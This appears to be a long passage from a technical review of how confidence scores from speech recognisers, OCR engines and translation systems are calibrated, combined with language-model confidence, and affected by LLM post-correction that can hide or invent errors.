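Many words consist of several tokens, so a confidence score for the whole word has to combine the token probabilities. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, found that taking the lowest token probability or multiplying them all worked better than averaging. If a name has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, the average is about 0.70, which hides how uncertain the second token is. Whisper can also write one spoken word in several ways, such as "cat", "Cat" or "C" plus "at", and it divides the probability between them.

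OCR engines usually give one score to each box of text they find, which may hold a word or a whole line. Translation systems produce token probabilities, as Whisper does, and a separate program called a quality estimator can also score the finished translation.

### Whisper in heavy noise

Whisper's confidence roughly tracked its accuracy until the noise was 5 to 10 dB louder than the speech. Huo and colleagues tried to correct the scores beyond that point. At signal-to-noise ratios from −18 to −5 dB, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7.

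Their repair builds on temperature scaling, a common way to make a model less confident. It divides every raw score by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose "fined" has a raw score of 4 and "fired" has 2, with no other candidates. Softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. With T = 2, the raw scores become 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 73% and 27%. "Fined" is still more likely, so the transcript doesn't change.

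One temperature for all tokens would also lower the confidence of tokens that were already well calibrated. Huo and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to flag tokens that were probably overconfident, using Whisper's probabilities, the token itself and a summary of the audio. A second small network chose a temperature above 1 for each flagged token. The classifier found about 70% of the overconfident tokens, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident.

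The table shows the results by noise level.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfident before | Overconfident after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

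ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.036 over the whole range from −18 to −5 dB, but it doubled between −5 and 0 dB. The share of overconfident tokens still fell in that higher range, so the method probably made many correct tokens underconfident. Huo and colleagues had trained the method only on recordings at −5 dB or worse.

Better calibration hardly helped to find the errors. The equal error rate, where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected, fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Even in the mildest noise it was around 25%, so a user who set the threshold at that point would accept about a quarter of the wrong tokens and reject about a quarter of the right ones.

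### Rare but large errors on clean speech

Average calibration can look excellent on clean speech because nearly every token is right and has high confidence. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, tested a recogniser on English audiobooks. Its softmax scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.018, but confidence and accuracy differed by 20 percentage points in the worst group of tokens.

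Part of the problem is that the recogniser can be underconfident. It compares several candidate transcripts and chooses the one with the best total score, so the chosen transcript can include a token that ranked second at its own position. That token can't have a probability above 50%, even if the rest of the sentence makes it almost certainly right.

Jia and Van hamme trained a network with about 600 parameters on each token's score and rank, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four best scores at its position. ECE fell to 0.003 and the worst gap to 4.5 points. Unlike most earlier methods, theirs doesn't need access to the recogniser's internal activations, so it works with several kinds of recogniser. But it needs the candidate scores, which a commercial service may not supply.

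### Finding the wrong words in a transcript

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. The table shows five of the systems. Precision is the share of flagged words that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the threshold flagged.

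| System | WER | Average confidence | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 92% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Whisper | 8% | 94% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 94% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 94% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Across all nine, precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose a Whisper transcript of 1,000 words has 80 wrong ones. At rates within these ranges, the threshold would flag about 90 words, 43 of them wrong and 47 right, and miss the other 37 errors. Only about 5% of the correct words would be flagged, but they would make up about half of the flags because most of the transcript is correct.

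Results would probably be worse in real use, because Kuhn and colleagues used the correct text to pick the best threshold for each transcript. The best thresholds averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so a threshold tuned on one system can't simply be reused on another. Raw confidence scores aren't comparable across systems either. Whisper, Deepgram and Google all averaged 94% confidence, but their word error rates ranged from 8% to 24%.

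Average confidence was a better guide to the accuracy of whole transcripts. Its rank correlation with word error rate was between −0.42 and −0.88, depending on the system. An archive could therefore use average confidence to choose which recordings to transcribe again, even if confidence scores can't locate the errors.

Kuhn and colleagues also had 36 people correct German transcripts while the recording played once. The participants removed 47% of the errors without underlining, 48% when the program underlined low-confidence words at a balanced threshold, and 45% when it underlined many more. People who can hear the recording may not need the confidence scores much, so this result doesn't show that the scores would be useless to a language model that receives only the transcript.

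### Scores on invented speech

Huo and colleagues removed obviously invented text before they measured confidence. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) studied invented text directly in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, using 3,611 Whisper-large-v3 transcripts of real business speech. Human annotators had found invented text in about 24% of the transcripts.

Whisper has three built-in warning signs: low average token probability, highly repetitive text, and a high estimated probability that nobody is speaking. A classifier that used all three reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 24% out of a possible 100%. Whisper's probabilities don't reliably distinguish invented text from ordinary words in poor audio.

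Having a language model read the transcript didn't work much better. Gemini 3 Flash, given examples and a list of phrases that Whisper often invents, reached 33% without a correct transcript for comparison, which is direct evidence that a language model in a cascade would miss many inventions. A classifier that read Whisper's internal activations reached 62% to 66%, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, so those activations contain useful signs of invention that Whisper's output scores don't reflect. All the detectors had trouble with single invented words such as "was".

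### OCR engines

Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection*, compared three commercial OCR engines with three open ones on receipts, forms and a private set of business documents. The table gives the range over four collections.

| Engine | Boxes with an error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Textract | 2–6% | 0.011–0.030 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2–6% | 0.014–0.030 |
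| Google | 1–10% | 0.023–0.036 |
| DocTR (open) | 9–20% | 0.025–0.054 |
| PaddleOCR (open) | 20–37% | 0.115–0.226 |
| EasyOCR (open) | 44–76% | 0.103–0.174 |

The commercial engines look far better calibrated partly because they made few mistakes. On the private documents, Google misread 1.2% of boxes and had an ECE of 0.036. If it had given every box 100% confidence, its ECE would have been only 0.012, but those scores would be useless for finding errors. EasyOCR and PaddleOCR boxes often cover a whole line, so one wrong letter makes the entire box wrong, and the score doesn't show where the error is.

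Hemmer and colleagues then asked whether the scores add anything to the text itself. They started from BERT, a small language model that represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their version, ConfBERT, mixes the engine's doubt into each embedding:

new embedding = (1 − α) × embedding + α × (1 − OCR confidence)

ConfBERT adds more to every number in the embedding as the engine's confidence falls, and adds nothing when the engine is certain. The weight α controls how much the confidence score counts. Results got worse when α was about 0.9 or more, because too little of the text remained.

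The table shows F1 for finding boxes that contain errors. "Scores" means a simple confidence threshold, "text" means ordinary BERT, and "both" means ConfBERT after extra training on artificial errors.

| Engine | Receipts: scores | Text | Both | Private documents: scores | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Google | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
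| DocTR | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| PaddleOCR | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Adding the scores to the text helped in all eight cases, although not always by much. The largest gain was for Amazon on the private documents, where F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The text alone was nearly useless for finding Google's errors there. A good engine's remaining errors may leave few traces in the text, but BERT also had very few errors to learn from, because the collection has only 119 documents. For Google and PaddleOCR on those documents, a plain threshold on the scores beat ConfBERT. F1 can't be compared between engines, since errors are easier to find where they are more common.

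### Handwriting and a single temperature

Handwriting recognition systems also tend to be overconfident. Tarride, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library*, found that most of PyLaia's confidence scores were between 0.97 and 0.99, although its character error rate ranged from about 1% to 16% across twelve collections.

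PyLaia reads a line in narrow vertical strips, many of which contain no new letter. Leaving those strips out of the line's average confidence score raised the score's rank correlation with accuracy from 0.52 to 0.60 on Norwegian letters and diaries. The method of calculating a score can therefore matter as much as the model it comes from.

Tarride and colleagues next applied temperature scaling. On a collection of Catalan marriage records, the linear correlation between score and accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.71. They chose a default temperature of 2, which worked reasonably well even on collections where another value was best. They note that scaling makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't make errors much easier to find, because it doesn't change the ranking. They didn't report ECE, so the higher correlation doesn't prove that a score of 90% meant 90% accuracy.

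### Vision-language models as OCR systems

PyLaia judges mainly by the shapes of letters, but newer vision-language models also rely heavily on what text is likely. Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, tested whether GPT-4o's token probabilities could locate its errors when it transcribed scanned pages of mathematics. He used entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates:

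H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The entropy of a token is 0 bits if the model is certain of it, and 1 bit if, for example, a blurred mark is equally likely to be a minus sign or a tilde. OpenAI's service returned only the five or ten most likely tokens, so Kaltchenko counted all the others as one, which can make the calculated entropy too low but never too high. He then averaged the entropy over every run of ten tokens and highlighted the three runs with the highest averages on each page.

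The test covered 12 pages at three resolutions. Three graduate students marked the errors, and Kaltchenko reports that the vast majority fell in the highlighted runs, with some false alarms. He gives no precision or recall. The students could also see the highlighting and often skipped the text outside it, so they may have missed errors there. The result is promising, but it doesn't show how many errors entropy would find.

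Entropy should work best where the image is ambiguous. In the invented example of the badly printed "fired", the model would give "fined" about 55% and "fired" about 41%, and this near-even split would raise the entropy. Entropy may work less well for the errors Gardella and colleagues found, in which names were replaced even though the print was clearly legible. They suggest using token probabilities to estimate uncertainty but did not test the idea.

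In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic and found that similar errors could differ in how much they depended on the image. A token probability doesn't distinguish what the model read from what it guessed, so a high probability can come from a guess as well as a reading.

### Translation probabilities

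Studies from the early 2020s found that translation systems were often confident in their mistakes. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested an English–German system in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020). The average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 1.4 points when it predicted each word after the correct preceding words, as in training, but 15.8 points when it continued from its own output, as in real use.

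That gap is probably too large, because the test compared each translation with a single reference and counted acceptable rewordings as errors. *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by having people mark only definite mistakes in 200 Chinese–English translations. The system still gave high probabilities to 35.8% of the wrong words and low probabilities to 24.9% of the right ones.

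Translation systems are particularly prone to giving a correct word low probability, because several equally good wordings may divide the probability between them. In OCR, normally only one reading is correct, so divided probability is a better sign of uncertainty than it is in translation.

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked whether a language model could avoid this problem by stating its confidence in each word. They used translations from English into five languages by Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, in which people had marked the errors. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model to rate each word, without telling it that the translation was its own. The table shows average results for some of the methods, with F1 for finding wrong tokens.

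| Score | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama 3 | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Stated number | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Stated phrase, such as "fairly certain" | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Every method beat random labels, but none found errors well. Entropy had the lowest ECE, though scoring every token at 100% would also have given an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.06, because the random results imply that only about 4% to 6% of tokens were wrong.

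The miscalibration here was mostly underconfidence, whereas the older warnings were about overconfidence. This could be because the models are newer and larger, or because human annotators don't count a valid synonym as a mistake.

Stated confidence had almost no correlation with token probability or entropy, with the highest average correlation at 0.17. Stated confidence and the token-based measures are both weak signals, but they might work better together because each could catch errors the other misses. Marashian and colleagues didn't combine them.

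### What quality estimation adds

A quality estimator takes the source text and its translation and predicts how a human would rate the translation, without needing a correct translation for comparison. Because it uses both texts, it can in principle catch a fluent translation with the wrong meaning, such as the Danish translation about stopping time when the English original is about stopping distance.

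Lu and colleagues compared both kinds of score with ratings by professional translators, and the table gives the correlations. The trained estimator learned from human ratings, and its figures come from an earlier paper.

| Score | Estonian to English | Romanian to English | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Token probability averaged over 30 altered runs | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
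| Trained quality estimator | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimator did best for all four language pairs, but a weaker estimator did worse than token probability for three of them, so a separate program isn't always better. Correlations were higher for translation into English, the usual direction in a cascade, but the languages also differed, so direction may not explain the difference.

Estimators have improved since then. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports that CometKIWI and similar estimators now perform as well as measures that compare the output with a correct translation. Language models can also mark which words are wrong and rate how serious each error is. The paper's scheme includes omissions, which token probabilities can't score because a missing word has no token. One early estimator based on GPT-4 did best at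 ranking whole translation systems, but a cascade has to detect whether a particular sentence is wrong. A quality rating of 80 out of 100 also doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the words an answer depends on are right.

### Choosing a score

| Score | Does it rank errors? | Is it calibrated? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser's word scores | Moderately; better for whole transcripts | Varies by system and noise | Invented or omitted speech |
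| Commercial OCR scores | Moderately | Low ECE, partly because errors are rare | Rare errors are hard to pick out |
| Open OCR scores | Varies by engine | DocTR fairly well; EasyOCR and PaddleOCR poorly | One score may cover a whole line |
| Vision-language token entropy | Promising, but no error-detection rates | Not measured | Possibly, confident guesses |
| Translation token probabilities | Weakly | Can be too high or too low | Several valid wordings |
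| Quality estimators | Best of the translation scores | Ratings need converting to probabilities | May not locate the error |

Before using a score as a probability, an organisation would need to measure the system's accuracy on a sample of its own documents or recordings and adjust the scores to match. It would need to do this separately for each upstream system, and probably for clean and noisy input too.

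Such a conversion can't help with missing words. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 omissions, about 2% of their word comparisons, because the recognisers gave them no score. An OCR system that skips the "Trucks 40" plate can still correctly give "50 mph" a score of 99%.

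## Can the language model be told what the upstream system was unsure of?

Developers can show a language model the upstream system's alternative readings or mark the doubtful words, and in some tests this made answers slightly more accurate. No study of these methods seems to have measured the model's confidence in its answers. A few studies checked the model's answers or commands, but most counted only errors in the transcript.

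### Weighting answers by transcript

Ideally, a cascade would answer the question once for every possible transcript and weight each answer by the transcript's probability:

P(answer | recording) = Σ P(transcript | recording) × P(answer | transcript)

Suppose a caller orders some chairs, and the speech recogniser gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.55 and "fifty" 0.45. When asked how many chairs the caller wants, the language model is 97% sure of whichever number it reads. The right confidence in "fifteen" is then:

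0.55 × 0.97 = 0.53

The model might also answer "fifteen" after reading "fifty", but that adds at most 0.01. An ordinary cascade passes on only "fifteen", so the model reports 97% confidence. A system with a 90% threshold would accept an answer that is wrong nearly half the time.

Weighting lowers confidence only when the doubtful word affects the answer. If the question is what the caller ordered, both transcripts give "chairs", and confidence stays at 97%. Multiplying the model's confidence by the transcript's probability would wrongly lower it to 53% here too.

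The number of possible transcripts grows quickly, since ten words with two readings each make 1,024. An n-best list keeps only the most likely ones, and the right one is often missing. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (Everson, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on spoken questions in which the top transcripts had a word error rate of 19.4%. Choosing the best transcript from every list would still have left an error rate of 12.8%.

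The method also needs calibrated transcript probabilities, which upstream systems often don't supply. If the recogniser gave "fifteen" 0.90 when 0.55 was right, the weighted confidence would be 0.87. A short list can cause the same problem. If the top two transcripts have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.09, rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.55 and 0.45, which hides the 0.80 that belongs to transcripts outside the list.

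Another risk is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose "fifteen" and "fifty" fit the sound equally well, but "fifteen" is four times as likely in such a sentence. The probability of "fifteen" should then be 80%. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems* (Naderi, Hermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that end-to-end recognisers learn which sentences are likely. The recogniser may therefore already report 80%. If a language model then favours "fifteen" four to one for the same reason, the combined odds become 16 to 1, or 94%.

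The formula above avoids this as long as the language model only answers the question and doesn't judge the transcripts, but many systems ask it to do both. *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition* (2025), for example, ranks transcripts by adding the log probabilities from the recogniser and the language model. Developers can try to estimate the recogniser's built-in language model and subtract its contribution, and *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) cites a 2025 method for one type of recogniser. Judging transcripts is safer when the language model has new evidence, such as an earlier email from the caller mentioning fifty guests.

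### Lists of transcripts in the prompt

A simpler approximation is to put the n-best list in the prompt and let the model weigh the candidates. In *PROGRES*, Tur, Moumen and Ravanelli (2024) gave language models the 10 or 20 most likely transcripts of each recording, ranked but without scores, and asked for a corrected version. One list began with "my knee wants to zoom" and also contained "my knee's wants tickets to zoe". The language model combined them into "my niece wants tickets to zoo", which lacks only the word "the".

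Tur and colleagues then added the new sentence to the list and chose the transcript with the best weighted sum of the recogniser's score and a plausibility score from Llama 3. When GPT-4 wrote the new sentences, WER fell from 12.4% to 9.3% for a recogniser trained on similar recordings, and from 42.9% to 40.8% for one trained on financial speech. Using GPT-4's sentences directly gave 9.4% and 42.7%, so the scoring helped mainly with the weaker recogniser.

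The combined score isn't a probability that the transcript is right, because Tur and colleagues gave each new sentence the recogniser's score for the top transcript without checking how well the new words matched the audio. When they did check, in a smaller test, the word error rate fell from 8.03% to 7.75%.

### Alternatives word by word

A word confusion network lists the alternative words at each position, which takes much less space than repeating whole sentences. Everson and colleagues wrote these networks as plain text, for example "how many total yards did denver game|gain?". They gave GPT-3.5 questions in this form, each with a correct passage containing the answer. The table shows how often its answers exactly matched the expected ones, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

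| Form of the question | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| Best transcript in the n-best list | – | 45.1% |
| Top transcript | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All alternatives | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| Alternatives with a probability of at least 0.3 | 35.3% | 44.7% |

The alternatives helped only when the prompt included an example, and then by 1.7 points at most. They made a smaller model, BLOOMZ-3B, less accurate even with an example. They also reduced accuracy when more than about 70% of the words were wrong, because the list filled up with wrong options.

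GPT-3.5's input left out the probabilities, which were used only to remove unlikely words, so the model couldn't distinguish a split of 0.55 to 0.45 from one of 0.69 to 0.31. The format also couldn't show that a word might not have been spoken at all. Everson and colleagues measured only accuracy, but an input such as "fifteen|fifty" at least gives a model a reason to lower its confidence.

A more recent version of the idea uses disagreement between recognisers. Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, ran three recognisers on each recording and marked the words on which they differed, including words that only some of them output. They trained a small text model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write the correct transcript from the marked output, and an audio-language model, Qwen2-Audio, to do the same with the recording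 as an additional input. The table shows WER for some of the test sets.

| Recordings | Best single recogniser | Voting by rule | Text model | Audio-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical call centre | 12.04% | 12.92% | 11.39% | 9.85% |
| Telecoms call centre | 15.32% | 15.52% | 15.29% | 14.59% |
| Insurance calls | 13.53% | 13.77% | 11.18% | 9.45% |
| Audiobooks | 1.74% | 2.22% | 2.96% | 2.26% |

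The text model did best on the insurance calls, which resemble its training data, and made the audiobook transcripts worse. One of the recognisers had trained on audiobooks from the same collection, so the other two mostly added errors. Each of the two models produces a single transcript, so a language model that later answers questions from it would again get no information about uncertainty.

### Models trained to use a transcript score

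A developer can also train a model to take the score itself as input. Kim, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) did this in *Modality Confidence Aware Training for Robust End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* for a small model that turns spoken requests into commands. The model receives the recogniser's internal representations of the text and the sound, along with a separate scorer's estimate of whether the transcript is right, so it can learn to rely more on the sound when the score is low.

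The share of commands that were entirely right rose from 68.37% to 68.78% with the weakest of three recognisers, and from 74.05% to 74.16% with the strongest. Even perfect scores would have raised these figures only to 69.66% and 74.90%. When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted perfect scores, they found that a score had to be right at least 87% of the time to help. They measured only accuracy. Their model needs the sound as well as the score, because a text-only model can use a low score to detect an error but not to work out what the speaker said.

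### Correcting speech transcripts first

Many developers instead ask a language model to correct the transcript before anyone uses it, but the model can also change words that were right. Naderi and colleagues therefore sent a transcript to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 only if Whisper's confidence in at least one word was below 0.7. The table shows word error rate (WER) on clearly read audiobooks.

| Whisper model | Transcripts sent | Uncorrected | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
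|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 87% | 8.13% | 6.55% | 5.65% |
| Medium | 64% | 4.27% | 3.42% | 3.54% |
| Large V3 | 53% | 2.78% | 2.86% | 3.21% |

Correction helped the weaker recognisers but slightly harmed the best one, even though the filter held back nearly half of its transcripts from correction. GPT-4 did more harm than GPT-3.5 on that recogniser.

Without such safeguards, the damage can be much larger. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V2 Mandarin transcripts and a short request to correct them. With this kind of prompt, language models sometimes refused, repeated words or continued the story. Fang and colleagues then added safeguards one at a time.

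| Method | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06% |
| Short request | 53.10% |
| First decide whether the sentence contains an error | 8.19% |
| Also find the word, consider its pronunciation, list alternatives and choose one | 7.05% |
| Also try again until the model prefers its correction to the original | 4.89% |
| Also check the format and the reasoning steps | 4.69% |

These safeguards work in three stages: detection, repeated correction and verification. The full method fully corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. It reduced wrong characters but raised the rate of missing ones from 0.29% to 0.49%. The same model makes and checks the corrections without access to the recording, so verification can catch a rambling answer more easily than a plausible wrong name. Fang and colleagues didn't test whether the model's stated preference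 for its own corrections was calibrated.

### Pointing out the errors

Telling the corrector which words are doubtful gave worse results in two tests. When Naderi and colleagues listed Whisper Tiny's low-confidence words and told GPT-3.5 to change only those, the best WER was 7.55%, compared with 6.65% without the list. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes one team that marked the probable errors in its prompt and also did worse than without the marks, which the team blamed on a lack of training data.

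Unreliable marks can't be the whole explanation. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, gave Qwen3-8B the exact location of every error in text from the same competition and asked it to replace each one. The error rate doubled, from 2.75% to 5.62%. Of 13,167 marked errors, the model changed 3,261, and 331 of those changes matched the correct text. Most of the other replies repeated the error or were unusable.

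The error locations were more useful after correction. When the same model rewrote each text in full, the error rate fell to 2.47%, and undoing every change that didn't touch a known error lowered it further to 2.29%. In real use the error locations are unknown, so Fonseca Cacho trained a small model to judge each change and undo the bad ones. This lowered the error rate for all five language models in the first test, for example from 1.49% to 1.06% for Qwen2.5-72B. But it raised the competition winner's rate from 0.50% to 0.65%, because most of the winner's changes that it undid were correct.

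This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring confidence, although it concerns corrections rather than answers. The correcting model's token probabilities barely separated helpful changes from harmful ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. The trained judge reached about 0.95 on similar held-out data and 0.87 to 0.91 on the competition texts.

### Gains and inventions in OCR correction

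In the competition, the winning team, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, cut the OCR error rate from 2.26% to 0.50% with a model further trained on about 80 billion tokens of mostly historical text. A British Library team reached 1.06% with ordinary models and a prompt. It also had the models output a confidence level for each error they found, but didn't use those levels in the corrections. Ehrmann and colleagues report that correctors often made unnecessary changes to text that was already nearly clean.

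How well a language model corrects OCR errors depends heavily on the model and the text. On historical newspapers, *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* found steady gains with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max, while Qwen3 32B raised one OCR system's character error rate (CER) from 3.66% to 4.80% by adding text. In *Opportunities and Challenges of LLMs as Post-OCR Correctors*, Koynov and Doan (2025) found that GPT-4o mini cut CER from 7.2% to 3.1% on nineteenth-century English crime reports but raised it from 14.9% to 17.7% on older, mostly German texts.

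CER can also be a poor measure of how useful the corrected text is. Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, corrected letters by the American labour leader Samuel Gompers. One small model they trained raised average CER from 20% to 30%, but more of the words in its output appeared in the correct text than before correction, and a program that looks for names did better on that output. They argue that historians expect gaps in their sources and worry more about invented content.

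### Does correction hide errors?

Correcting a transcript with a language model can make its errors harder to notice. Whisper transcribed "pour mayonnaise over all chill and serve" as "parme a nays overall chill and serve", and in Naderi's test GPT-3.5 changed this to "parmesan over all chill and serve". WER fell from 57% to 29%, but a reader could no longer tell that the ingredient was wrong. When correcting one badly garbled crime report, Llama 3.3 70B wrote two fluent sentences about a "Mr. Miller", who does not appear in the OCR text. GPT-4o mini left some of the same passage illegible, so a reader could at least see that something was wrong there.

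Correction can also introduce hidden errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) describes a model that changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores".

None of these studies counted visible and hidden errors before and after correction, so how often this happens is unknown. In Koynov and Doan's averages for the crime reports, GPT-4o mini removed 76% of word errors but only 58% of character errors, so each remaining wrong word contained about 80% more character errors than before. The model may have replaced some misspellings with entirely different words, or it may have fixed the easy words and left the garbled ones alone.

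Long invented passages are the easiest to catch, because a program can compare the corrected text with the original. Koynov and Doan counted added passages of at least six characters. GPT-4o mini added an average of 0.09 per crime report, and Llama added 0.26. On another German collection, Llama added 1.55 per document, averaging 87 characters each. The same comparison would show that "parme a nays" had become "parmesan", but not whether the change was right. Developers could give the answering model both versions so that it can identify which words are guesses.

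Another option is to leave doubtful phrases out. *Pisets* suggests this for speech because a wrong transcript can distort a later summary or harm someone's reputation. Omitting a phrase would replace a possible hidden error with a gap, which helps only if the transcript marks the gap.

Correcting the text seems likely to make the model more confident in its answers, since it removes the signs that might have made the model cautious. It doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. Piryani and colleagues found that when they corrected the OCR text first, they got fewer of the expected answers.

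### Asking the speaker

In a live conversation, the system can ask the speaker to repeat words that the transcript has lost. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) trained a detector on paired recordings of the same speech from a distant and a close microphone. It learned to flag words that the recogniser would probably get right in the clearer recording. The speaker repeats the flagged words, and a language model may change only that part of the transcript.

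In one collection of meeting recordings, the detector found 33% of the wrong tokens, compared with 4% for entropy, when the threshold was set so that 70% of flagged tokens were wrong. Repetition cut word error rate by up to 24%, but it doesn't help with homophones, which sound the same however clearly the speaker says them.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, also tell the language model why a word is doubtful. Their detectors distinguish noise, unfamiliar words and missing speech, so GPT-5.2 can ask the user to repeat a phrase or spell a name. The detector for missing speech found 56% of omissions on average, and ordinary word scores would flag none of them. The questions reduced WER by up to 31% and improved results on a later dialogue task by up to 19%. However, GPT-5.2 also played the user, and in the main tests a clean synthetic voice read out the simulated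 user's replies, so the gains would probably be smaller with real callers on noisy lines.

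## Does a combined confidence score beat either one alone?

In most published tests, a combined score beats either one alone. Classifiers that combined several signals separated right answers from wrong ones much better than a language model's own confidence did. But most of these tests cover fields on invoices, receipts and forms. The OCR signal they used was mainly whether the OCR text matched the model's answer, not how confident the OCR engine was. In the two largest tests, the models read the page image, so those tests didn't evaluate cascades.

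### Simple rules and trained classifiers

The simplest rule multiplies the two scores. If an OCR engine gives an invoice total a score of 0.90 and the language model's confidence in its answer is 0.95, the product is 0.855. If both scores are calibrated, this is the chance that the text is right and the model answers correctly from it. It leaves out the chance of a right answer from wrong text, which is the second term in P(right). The product is therefore about right for an account number that appears once, but too low for a date that the rest of the page confirms. It is also too low if a visible error has already lowered the model's confidence, because multiplying then counts the same uncertainty twice.

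Another rule takes the lower of the two scores. Suppose the total has an OCR score of 0.99 and an answer confidence of 0.60, while the due date has 0.78 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 0.59 for the total and 0.61 for the due date, so both fields look about equally doubtful. Taking the minimum gives 0.60 and 0.78, so the due date looks much safer. The minimum is the better estimate if one smudge lowered both of the date's scores, while the product is better if separate problems lowered them.

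A trained classifier learns the rule from answers that people have already checked. It can learn, for instance, that a low OCR score matters more for an amount than for a company name. But it needs those checked answers, and what it learns may not hold for other kinds of documents.

Simple rules also fail when the scores aren't comparable. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (2019) tested 502 combinations of nine speech recognisers that Apple had used for Siri. For each recording, the combined system kept the transcript with the highest average word confidence. With uncalibrated scores, it made more errors than its best single recogniser in 78.1% of the experiments.

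### Which words the upstream score must cover

An average confidence score for the whole page is nearly useless for judging one answer. If a page has 300 words, and the OCR engine gives the invoice total 0.55 and every other word 0.98, the average is still 0.979. A smudged footer could lower the average more without affecting the answer. Xia and colleagues' survey describes this as a common problem, in which systems produce a score at one level and use it at another.

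When the model copies its answer from the page, a program can search the OCR text for that value and use the scores of the matching words. If the answer has several words or tokens, the program must combine their scores. *Native Association* (2026), which reads numbers on sports shirts, found no material difference between averaging the token probabilities and taking the lowest. Those numbers have only one or two tokens, and the choice probably matters more for a long address. *Pisets* found that taking the lowest probability worked better for transcribed words.

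*VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that checking extracted values against OCR text helps more when the values are located accurately on the page. Gemini 3 Flash extracted values from forms and invoices, and a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, marked where each value appeared. A program then checked whether the OCR words in the marked area matched the value. Before further training, Qwen marked the right area for only 42% of fields, and the check raised the AUROC for spotting correct values from 0.730 to 0.773. After further training, Qwen marked the right area for 85% of fields, and the check raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.906.

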